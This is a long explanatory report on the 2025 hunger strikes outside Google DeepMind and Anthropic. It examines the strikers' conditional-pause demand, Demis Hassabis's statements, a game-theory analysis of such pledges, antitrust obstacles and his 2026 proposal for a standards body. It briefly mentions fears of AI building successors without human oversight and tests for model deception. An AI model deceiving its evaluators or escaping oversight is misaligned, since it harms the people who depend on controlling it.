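# The September 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind and its appeal to Demis Hassabis

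## What happened outside DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two artificial intelligence companies. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind in London, where they asked the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that DeepMind would halt its most advanced work if all the other major AI companies did the same. The three men took water, electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. Reichstadter and Trazzi both gave medical reasons for stopping.

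The men objected to a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay Business Insider based on a conversation with him, Trazzi defined AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. He did not think the models of 2025 could directly cause a catastrophe. He thought the danger would start when AI could do AI research and build its own successors without human oversight, and that this would more likely than not happen before 2030. The strikers were worried about "frontier models", the most capable general AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make.

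Google DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models and has its headquarters in Pancras Square, London. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive throughout the strike and left that post in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the company has presented safety research as a large part of its purpose. The strikers called on Hassabis and Amodei to act on a one-sentence statement both had signed in 2023, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from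 AI should be a global priority.

### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Reichstadter, 45, had protested for other causes before AI. According to SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, he first heard of the risks of AGI around 2000, while studying mathematics and physics. He later ran a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he fasted outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to demand that she declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Morgan (2026), who profiled him for the magazine UnHerd, writes that the launch of ChatGPT later that year made his old worry about AI concrete.

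According to Morgan, Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting another activist, Sam Kirchner, through a group called Pause AI. The two men wanted to break the law, which Pause AI does not allow its members to do, so they started their own group, Stop AI. Reichstadter explained in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* that the groups also have different aims. Pause AI opposes building superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) until someone can do it safely, while Stop AI holds that nobody should ever build it.

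Stop AI's best-known actions took place at OpenAI. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the company's front door and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Police cited the protesters and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged Reichstadter and two other activists over the blockades, and he began his fast expecting to go on trial that month. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reported that in November the court postponed the trial again, to 5 December. By Morgan's account, Reichstadter was still waiting for trial in February 2026. A jury convicted his co-defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, later that year.

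It is not entirely clear whether the hunger strike was a Stop AI action. Wilkins's Futurism article, *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, describes it as one, and Levy lists a 30-day hunger strike among the group's actions. Morgan, however, writes that Reichstadter had left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Morgan's account is probably more reliable because it is later and draws on long conversations with Reichstadter. Reichstadter still stayed close to the group, and was sending listeners to its website on day 16.

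His last meal was chicken and pasta on 31 August, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Sources differ by one day on when the strike began. The Standard and Morgan both put him outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street on 1 September, with a folding chair and a chalkboard showing the day of the strike. SFGATE's reporter counted 9 September as the eighth day, and Zhou, in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025) for The Epoch Times, counted 10 September as the ninth, which both imply a start on the 2nd. He may have counted from the first day employees were at work, since the 1st was Labor Day, a US public holiday, but this is a guess.

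On the first day, Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in the lobby, though he told Business Insider that he had delivered it to Amodei's desk. The account with the guard is more specific, and no outlet established whether Amodei read the letter. It asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to stop the global race. Reichstadter told Zhou that if Amodei would not do so, he should meet Reichstadter face to face and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger.

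When The Standard's reporter visited on 12 September, Reichstadter listed three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to end the race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. The first demand required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. His condition for ending the hunger strike was much more modest. He said he would continue until Amodei agreed to a meeting.

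Anthropic did not grant him a meeting or respond publicly while he sat there, and reporters who asked the company for comment got no response either. On 9 September, SFGATE found him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him. Three days later, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who was considering a fast of her own, was with him. He ended his strike after 30 days, around the end of the month. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down" and that Amodei had still not replied.

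### Trazzi and Sheremet outside DeepMind

Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud in France, had studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He then did research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in April 2024, and worked as an AI and software engineer. By 2025 he was mostly making a podcast on AI safety, short videos, and a documentary about AI policy in the United States.

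Trazzi began his strike on or about 5 September, the date given in ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. By 6 September, Remmelt (2025) had copied his opening statement from X to the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. In the statement, Trazzi said he had come in support of Reichstadter. Reichstadter told Futurism that nobody had coordinated the protests beforehand, which is consistent with Trazzi's statement if Trazzi saw the first strike and decided to follow it. Trazzi made a different demand from Reichstadter's, asking Hassabis for a conditional pause pledge, a public promise by one company to halt frontier development if all the other major companies do.

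Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, flew over and joined him within a day or two, on 6 September by The Standard's count. He made the same request of Hassabis and announced that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, whereas Reichstadter had set no limit on his fast. The two men on the square spent their days talking to passers-by, some of whom worked at DeepMind.

Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, announcing it on X on Thursday 11 September. According to The Standard, his post said that he had had a fainting episode and that two doctors had recommended he stop. Accounts differ on whether he fainted or only came close. The Standard's reporter went to Howard Street the next afternoon expecting to hear a call between Reichstadter and Trazzi, and learned there that Trazzi had already stopped.

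The call took place on the Saturday, with Sheremet in Trazzi's place. Reichstadter told him the story of Sodom, the city that God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people in it, and wondered whether there were ten people of integrity at Anthropic. Sheremet told him to keep it up. Sheremet remained the only person fasting in London until 22 September, when he stopped after 16 days. ThePrint also reports 16 days but gives the end date as 23 September. The earlier date is more likely, because 16 days counted from the 6th end on the 22nd.

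ThePrint's article is mainly about a fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, India, who fasted at home on a YouTube livestream from about mid-September. He was in touch with the others and interviewed Reichstadter for his channel. In his post *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he called for the US and Chinese governments to agree to a treaty pausing AI research. He wrote that he was open to fasting outside an AI company's office if someone solved his visa and funding problems. He also said that he wanted attention and would not fast to death.

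### How the press covered it

Reichstadter is the only striker whom reporters certainly saw in person. SFGATE, The Epoch Times and The San Francisco Standard all sent someone to Howard Street between 9 and 12 September, and most of the physical detail above comes from them. SFGATE's reporter described Reichstadter's fears, including AI-designed biological weapons and a gradual displacement of people from government. Zhou presented his fears alongside warnings from Elon Musk and OpenAI, and the scientist Gary Marcus's view that current AI does not work very well. The Standard's two reporters focused mostly on the bond between the men in the two cities.

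Readers learned about the London strike more often through interviews and posts on X, though Trazzi wrote during the strike that journalists were speaking to the pair in person and remotely. Business Insider published two early pieces. The first, a news story titled *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, came out around 8 September and drew on a phone interview with Reichstadter and a conversation with Trazzi. It presented the strikes alongside the AI industry's own warnings, including Amodei's forecast that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The second, an essay by Trazzi, followed on the fourth day of his fast. Other sites then drew on Business Insider's reporting, including TechSpot in midian182's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*.

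Futurism also ran two pieces by Joe Wilkins. In the first, built around Reichstadter's posted statement, Wilkins sided with the protester but told readers that AGI is probably decades away, if it comes at all, and that talk of a race toward it helps AI companies keep their investors and scare off regulators. Reichstadter believed nearly the opposite. *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, the second piece, is based on an interview in which Reichstadter made his own case.

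Larger outlets covered the strike a little later. The Verge published a feature by Hayden Field, *The hunger strike to end AI*, in September. The Telegraph ran an article by Matthew Field with a headline about "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". The passage Murrell quotes from it in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) is more sympathetic than the headline and focuses on executives who signed a warning about extinction and then put hundreds of billions of dollars into new models. The evidence that Sky News covered the strike is Trazzi's own statement in the post announcing his 22-minute documentary about it, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026).

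Some of the reports contain mistakes. Decrypt, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, gave Reichstadter's age as 56, but Business Insider, The Standard and The Epoch Times, which all interviewed him, gave it as 45. Decrypt also reported that Trazzi stopped in the same week as Sheremet, but according to Trazzi's own post, his last day was a week and a half earlier. ThePrint's headline calls Shadrach a Berkeley graduate, but the only Berkeley credential in the article is a training programme in machine-learning safety. Business Insider reported that Reichstadter's Miami fast lasted 15 days and The Standard reported 14, perhaps because they counted the first day differently. Morgan writes that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the strikes. This is true of Anthropic, but DeepMind gave the press a statement.

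Some outlets also misreported the demands, which was a more consequential error. The Standard reported that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies also paused. TechSpot reported that both men were calling for a pause, and Business Insider's summary said both demanded that AI companies halt development. In his letter and public statement, Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop whether or not other companies did. The men in London asked Hassabis only to say what DeepMind would do if every other company stopped too.

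## What the strikers asked of Hassabis and what he had already said

### The wording of the demand

Trazzi made two requests in the opening statement that Remmelt copied to LessWrong. He urged everyone at DeepMind, from directors to ordinary staff, to do all they could to end the race toward more powerful general AI. He also asked Hassabis specifically "to publicly state that DeepMind will halt the development of frontier AI models" if every other major AI company agreed to do the same. Sheremet repeated both requests almost word for word when he joined, and noted that Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

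Trazzi made a more specific request in a letter to Hassabis, asking for a halt that covered companies in both the West and China. He saw the pledge as a first step and expected governments, rather than the companies themselves, to enforce the halt later.

The two public statements don't specify how long the halt would last, who would decide when to end it, which companies count as "major" or how capable a model must be to count as "frontier". The best-known earlier call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, was more precise. In the passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all key actors, and to be imposed by governments if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Trazzi was asking for much less,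 since Hassabis could have met his demand with one sentence and DeepMind would not have had to stop anything that day.

Some press accounts changed what DeepMind would halt. The San Francisco Standard wrote of halting development, as the strikers did. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* describes a commitment to release no new frontier models if other leading firms agree to a pause. Trazzi's own essay for Business Insider, which technewsforg33ks (2025) reposted, also refers to releases, and the summary above it omits the condition about other companies.

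The difference between halting releases and halting development matters because a company that stops releasing models can keep training them and use them for AI research, the step Trazzi feared most. A halt to releases would cost the company revenue and leave that danger in place. Its one advantage is that anyone can see whether a company has released a model, while a training run inside a data centre is much harder to spot from outside. The demand was almost certainly about development, because the strikers themselves wrote both London statements, which use that word, whereas Business Insider edited the essay from a conversation.

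The condition distinguishes this request from the unconditional halt Reichstadter wanted from Anthropic. Trazzi said in the essay that he was not asking for one lab to halt alone.

### What Hassabis had said before the strike

During the strike, Trazzi defended the demand in a LessWrong discussion. He thought Hassabis could reasonably say what the strikers asked, given all his public statements about AI safety, and that a company such as DeepMind would give in to the demand. Some of Hassabis's statements support this, but fewer than Trazzi suggested.

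The best and oldest evidence for Trazzi dates from March 2022, when Hassabis told the presenter Hannah Fry on DeepMind's own podcast that as AI approached a "gray zone" before AGI, the best thing might be to pause the push for more performance. Researchers could then study the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. He suggested some signs of having reached that zone, such as an AI producing a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that holds up.

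Hassabis made this statement about halting development without any protester asking for it. If he would consider pausing near AGI, he ought to find it easier to pause if all his rivals do too. But he said "might", tied the pause to a stage that he did not think AI had reached, and left it unclear whether he meant DeepMind or the whole industry. The pledge Trazzi wanted did not depend on AI reaching such a stage, so Hassabis could have held to everything he said in 2022 and still answered that September 2025 was too early to pause.

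The extinction statement of May 2023 is much weaker support, even though the strikers relied on it most. Its signatories ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not agree on how to reduce it. Someone could sign it while favouring a halt, regulation, or more safety research at a company that keeps building AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also signed it, and both he and Amodei kept building AI. Hassabis had not signed the pause letter two months earlier, which is some evidence that he did not think the risk of extinction called for a pause at that point.

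In his remarks about speed and racing, Hassabis expressed worry without committing DeepMind to anything. In an interview with Time in January 2023, he advised against "moving fast and breaking things". On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said that racing was good for progress but might tempt some developers to cut corners on safety, and he asked how the leading companies, and even nations, could coordinate more. The coordination he wanted could mean a joint halt, but it could also mean sharing safety tests, or agreeing on standards and continuing development.

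His proposals for international bodies go further. In the Guardian in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, he suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments. After that he wanted an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the jointly funded European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. By early 2025 he was describing a CERN for AGI, where countries would jointly carry out the last stages of research, and an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe projects and deal with them.

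An inspectorate of this kind could police a halt, solving a problem that the pledge leaves open. But inspectors could equally oversee continued development, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear power. Although the CERN for AGI would still build AGI, it comes closer to what the strikers wanted, because it is hard to see how companies could race each other if the final work took place in a shared laboratory.

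Hassabis may also not have wanted a halt on any terms. In the same *60 Minutes* interview, he put AGI five to ten years away and said that AI might help end all disease within a decade or so. Someone who believes this would see serious harm in every year of delay, even if no rival gained from it. To infer from his record that he would make the pledge, one must also assume he thought the danger was already close enough to outweigh that harm, and he had not said so.

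### How a conditional pledge works

Trazzi told Business Insider, in a remark that The Hans India reprinted, that once enough company leaders had made the promise in public, "you get global coordination around a pause." Whether he is right depends on what the companies want, as an example with two companies shows. Its numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| What happens | Payoff if a joint halt is best | Payoff if racing alone is best |
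|---|---|---|
| Both companies halt | 4 | 4 |
| Both companies race | 2 | 2 |
| A company races while its rival halts | 3 | 5 |
| A company halts while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, each company would rather halt with its rival than win the race, perhaps because it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. Both may still race. If a company thinks its rival will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Halting is worth more only if *p* is above two thirds. If both companies want a joint halt but each thinks the other is only 60% likely to halt, both will race and get 2 instead of 4.

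A conditional pledge removes this risk. The company promises to halt only if its rival does, so it never ends up with 0. If the rival refuses, both keep racing and neither is worse off. If the rival accepts, both get 4, and neither gains by breaking its word, since racing alone yields only 3. They kept racing because neither knew what the other wanted, and public statements can help with that.

They can't remove it completely. In the middle column, a company that plans to race still does better if its rival halts (3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise to halt without intending to. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about promises in games of this type. The pledge is safest when each company can see the other stopping.

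In the right-hand column, a promise achieves very little by itself, because a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival halts, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The company would still be willing to sign, since signing has no downside and the rival might really halt, but it would then keep racing in secret.

Inspection can change this. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the rival then starts racing again at once, so that the cheat gets 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*, which is less than 4 when *q* is above one third. In this made-up case, catching a little over a third of cheats makes honesty the better choice, even without fines. If the inspectors find the secret work only after it has produced a big lead, the threat to resume racing is a much weaker deterrent, and in practice governments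 have to be able to punish the cheat or shut the project down.

Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt if *all* the other major companies agreed, which gives each of them a veto and makes the condition harder to meet as the number of companies grows. If there were five others, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be about one in three. Requiring agreement from only most of the leading companies would be easier to meet, but would bring back the fear of losing to any company that stayed out.

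### Samin's objection

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who also opposed the hunger strikes as a tactic, replied to Trazzi on LessWrong that the condition would never be met, because it was extremely unlikely that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. He argued that such a promise would therefore do nothing to slow AI, and asked why the strikers did not want Hassabis to lobby the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped its own companies.

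Another commenter, who was also sceptical of the hunger strikes, thought that this missed the point of the demand. Because the other companies wouldn't agree, the commenter argued, DeepMind could make the promise while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign for a pause would gain a major publicity win. Samin had already conceded part of this, writing that the statement would be helpful for communicating the company's position, though not as a commitment.

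The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both value the promise for what people would learn from it. But the easier the promise is to make, the less they learn. If Hassabis expected never to have to keep it, he could make it whether or not he wanted a halt. It would still have some value, because journalists and employees could hold him to it later, and the next chief executive would find it harder to say that nobody else was willing. The public would have learned more from a request to governments for a halt, because a government might grant it.

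By 2026 many people inside the industry had taken something like Samin's route. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes an open letter signed by engineers and executives at the frontier of AI. According to Notebookcheck, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, in case AI began to automate AI research. They did not ask for a stop. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to ease off first, which is the fear of ending up with 0 in the example. They also wanted others to be able to verify the slowdown, so they evidently did not think promises were enough.

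Trazzi's letter answers some of this, since he too expected governments to enforce the pause eventually. But he wanted the company leaders to speak first to make government action easier, whereas Samin thought the companies could not move until the government did.

### The antitrust obstacle

Samin's side can also argue from competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly may do that. On 18 September 2026, a year after the strikes, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on this theory. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

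The plaintiffs say most of the alleged agreement took place on 12 September, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in agreement. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that Hassabis allegedly called the essay the right path forward and connected it to the standards body he had proposed that July. The plaintiffs also point to a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since July. They argue that subscribers now pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order against the arrangement.

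The case is relevant to the London demand because of its evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that its only factual sources are press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

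A conditional pause pledge is worded much like an offer. If Hassabis had said in 2025 that DeepMind would halt if its rivals did, and the rivals had then said the same, a plaintiff could have made a similar but stronger case against the companies, because they would have promised to stop altogether. A single pledge that nobody answers is not an agreement under Section 1, but it could still draw action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, which also pursues companies that invite rivals to collude. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public earnings call to set out terms for ending a price war.

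None of this proves that a safety pledge would be illegal, because the plaintiffs' theory is untested. They also concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet shown up in any product. When Levine updated his account on 3 October 2026, all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No judge had yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the companies had broken the law.

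The antitrust obstacle may be smaller than the lawsuit suggests. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver implies. Joint safety testing is easier to defend than a halt, though, because a halt directly restricts output. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities, which is closer to a halt, as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection.

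Lobbying for a government halt, as Samin suggested, avoids most of the legal risk. Even the plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Getting a government to agree is harder. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators tried to put such an exemption into the defence bill. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging",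 a way to keep competitors out.

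## How DeepMind and Hassabis responded

Amanda Carl Pratt, Google DeepMind's communications director, responded to the hunger strike with a general statement to The Verge in September 2025. The statement did not address the strike's demand or what DeepMind would do if its rivals agreed to halt. Hassabis did not answer Trazzi's letter, and Google declined to say why.

Accounts of the strike tend to merge these facts. The first news stories, from around 8 September, reported that DeepMind had not immediately replied to reporters, which was probably true at the time. Morgan's later claim that neither company responded is right only if it means that neither answered the demands.

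The reason for the silence is unclear, and Pratt's statement fits several explanations. Hassabis may have disagreed with the demand, or he may have partly agreed but not wanted to show that a hunger strike gets results. Google's lawyers may also have worried that a public promise to halt if competitors did would look like an invitation to collude.

### What employees told the strikers

Trazzi reported a warmer response from some DeepMind employees. During the protest, he wrote on LessWrong that he had received a lot of support on the street, including from employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. When he released his film, he wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally. He also described one DeepMind employee who thought human extinction from AI was more likely than not but valued the company's caution.

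All of this comes from Trazzi, who wanted the strike to succeed. He probably did have these conversations, since he spent about a week outside the office talking to passers-by. But the employees who stopped to talk to him were not a representative sample of the staff, and some will have been kind to him without agreeing with him. His accounts can't establish how many employees sympathised, or whether any took the demand to a manager.

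A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, expressed views similar to the employee's under his own name. He wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People who think this way have a reason to stay in their jobs, because if a careful company drops out, less careful ones carry on without it. That is an argument against the unconditional halt Reichstadter wanted, but not against the London demand, under which the less careful companies would have to stop too.

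Better evidence of concern among DeepMind's staff comes from the following summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on 29 July that the open letter asking Washington to help prepare a slowdown had passed 1,200 signatures. The signatories spoke for themselves, so this evidence doesn't depend on Trazzi's account. But they signed ten months after the strike, and nothing connects their signatures to it.

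### "I think so"

Hassabis came closest to the pledge in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. The 26-minute interview covered Google's competitors, robotics, China and what AI still lacked, according to the summary in *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Chang asked whether, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause the development of bigger models, he would advocate for a pause so that regulation and society could catch up.

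"I think so," Hassabis said. He then described his old idea of a CERN for AI, which he wanted to involve philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as technologists. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The exchange appears at length in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reprints an account by the journalist Robert Wright.

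The strikers had asked DeepMind to commit to a halt. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would *advocate* a pause, which he could sincerely do for years without binding DeepMind to anything. His answer, "I think so", is also a hedge, although in a live interview it may just be how he says yes. On the most generous reading, he was willing to argue for a pause that everyone else had already accepted, but he made no commitment for his company.

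Hassabis also changed the condition as he spoke. Chang's premise, that all the other big companies are on board, was very close to the strikers' own, but Hassabis didn't simply accept it. He may only have meant that it was unrealistic. But if he meant that governments everywhere must agree first, his condition was harder to meet than the strikers', since a handful of companies could all stop without a worldwide agreement. The "minimum standards" he wanted the world to agree on are much less than a pause, because countries could agree on safety tests and keep building.

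A smaller difference is that Chang asked about "bigger" models, while the strikers wanted to stop the development of frontier models. A company can advance the frontier without making its models larger, by training them better or giving them more time to reason.

Wright reported that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online, but he thought their praise was excessive. He called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon, which had been a problem with the demand from the start.

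Still, the answer had some value, because Hassabis had argued against pauses before. He told his biographer that he hadn't signed the 2023 pause letter because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a long pause might make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving while AI research stood still, so when the pause ended, a gifted programmer with a home computer might be able to do what only a few companies, whose leaders at least know each other, can do now.

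Chang's hypothetical removes the first objection, since everyone joins, but the danger from hardware remains. Either Hassabis had come to think the benefits of a pause outweighed that danger, or he was imagining a short pause, or he wasn't thinking about the danger when Chang asked. In a written pledge, he would have had to say how long a pause he had in mind.

### Did the strike cause the answer?

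The timing is consistent with the strike having had an influence. It ended in September 2025 and was covered by several large outlets. Four months later Chang, a well-known journalist, asked Hassabis about something very similar to the strike's demand. The strike could have suggested the question to Chang, or it could have changed what Hassabis believed or felt able to say in public.

The route through Chang is the more plausible of the two, since by January she could have read about the demand in The Verge or Business Insider. But she could also have thought of the question without the strike. The 2023 letter had already called for a pause that included all key actors, and "would you stop if the others did?" is an obvious question for an executive who complains about a race. The exchange doesn't show where she got it.

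Hassabis mostly repeated views he had expressed before the strike. He had talked about pausing near AGI in 2022 and had also already proposed a CERN for AGI. He told Chang that he had "been on record" and that this was "always my dream". He did not mention the protest. Only his "I think so" went beyond his earlier interviews, and a direct question is enough to explain it.

Dario Amodei, who was at Davos the same week, took much the same position as Hassabis, even though Reichstadter had asked Amodei's company for something different, an unconditional halt. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", and Amodei said he would prefer that. Amodei also said it was hard to get an enforceable agreement in which both sides slow down. Jamie Dimon, the head of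 JPMorgan Chase, also suggested that the rollout of AI might have to slow to avoid civil unrest.

If two rivals gave the same answer to different demands, their shared circumstances probably shaped it more than the wording of the letter in London did. Both were in the AI race and increasingly believed that AGI was near. The comparison is imperfect because both men also had a hunger striker outside their offices, and each may have been echoing the other.

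The strike probably did not change Hassabis's view on pausing, but it may have made someone somewhat more likely to ask him about it. Chang could settle the second point by saying what prompted her question.

### The marches of 2026

The strike's supporters went further and credited public pressure for Hassabis's answer. Trazzi went on to organise marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. The sign-up page for the first march said that the organisers had asked Hassabis for a commitment in September, and that he had since said he would be open to it, with international coordination as a key bottleneck. It concluded, "Public pressure works" (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The page describes his answer fairly, but the organisers had no evidence that public pressure had prompted it.

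The march on 21 March 2026 was to start at Anthropic's office on Howard Street, where Reichstadter had sat, and go on to OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The organisers now wanted Amodei, Altman and Musk to make the pledge. They said they left Hassabis off the list because he had "taken the first step".

The organisers had improved the demand in the meantime. Under the new wording, a company would commit to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world "credibly" did the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. This fixed one of the worst gaps in the London statements, which included no way to verify that the other labs had stopped. The organisers still didn't say how long the pause would last or who would end it.

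The organisers again appealed to Hassabis for the second march, which they first set for 27 June and held on 11 July. On the new sign-up page, Stop The AI Race (2026) again cited his Davos answer and said it would ask him, Amodei and Altman to state publicly whether they would pause if every other major AI company did. The request suggests that the organisers did not think Hassabis had already made that pledge. They also complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

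The second march went from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, with a marching band. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) put the crowd in "the low hundreds". He took part and called that a big crowd, so he had no motive to undercount. He joined because he admired the demand, which he thought was clear and something the companies could conceivably grant. He said he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

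Sloan also quoted a recent post by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, that came closer to the demand than anything Hassabis had said. The institute wrote that if systems existed to verify that other developers had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did so too. Trazzi replied that this was an expectation, not a commitment.

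He was right about the wording, because "We expect that we would" leaves the company free to decide later that it expected wrongly. But by that standard the Davos answer was even weaker. Anthropic had put in writing what it would probably do, while Hassabis had told an interviewer what he thought he would advocate. The organisers had praised Hassabis's answer as a first step, which makes more sense as a way to put pressure on the other companies than as a reading of what he said.

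### The July 2026 essay

On 14 July, three days after the second march, Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would probably pay for most of the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts.

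Under the plan, companies would first volunteer their frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release", and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could take further steps, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary."

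That last clause bears on the strikers' demand, and in some ways comes closer to it than Hassabis's January remarks at Davos. It concerns development as well as release, and it covers all the leading companies together. Hassabis also wrote it unprompted, whereas at Davos he was answering someone else's hypothetical. But he says only that the body "could" coordinate a slowdown, he doesn't identify who would deem it necessary, and a slowdown would fall short of a halt. He makes no commitments for DeepMind in the essay, not even that it would be the first to hand over its models for testing.

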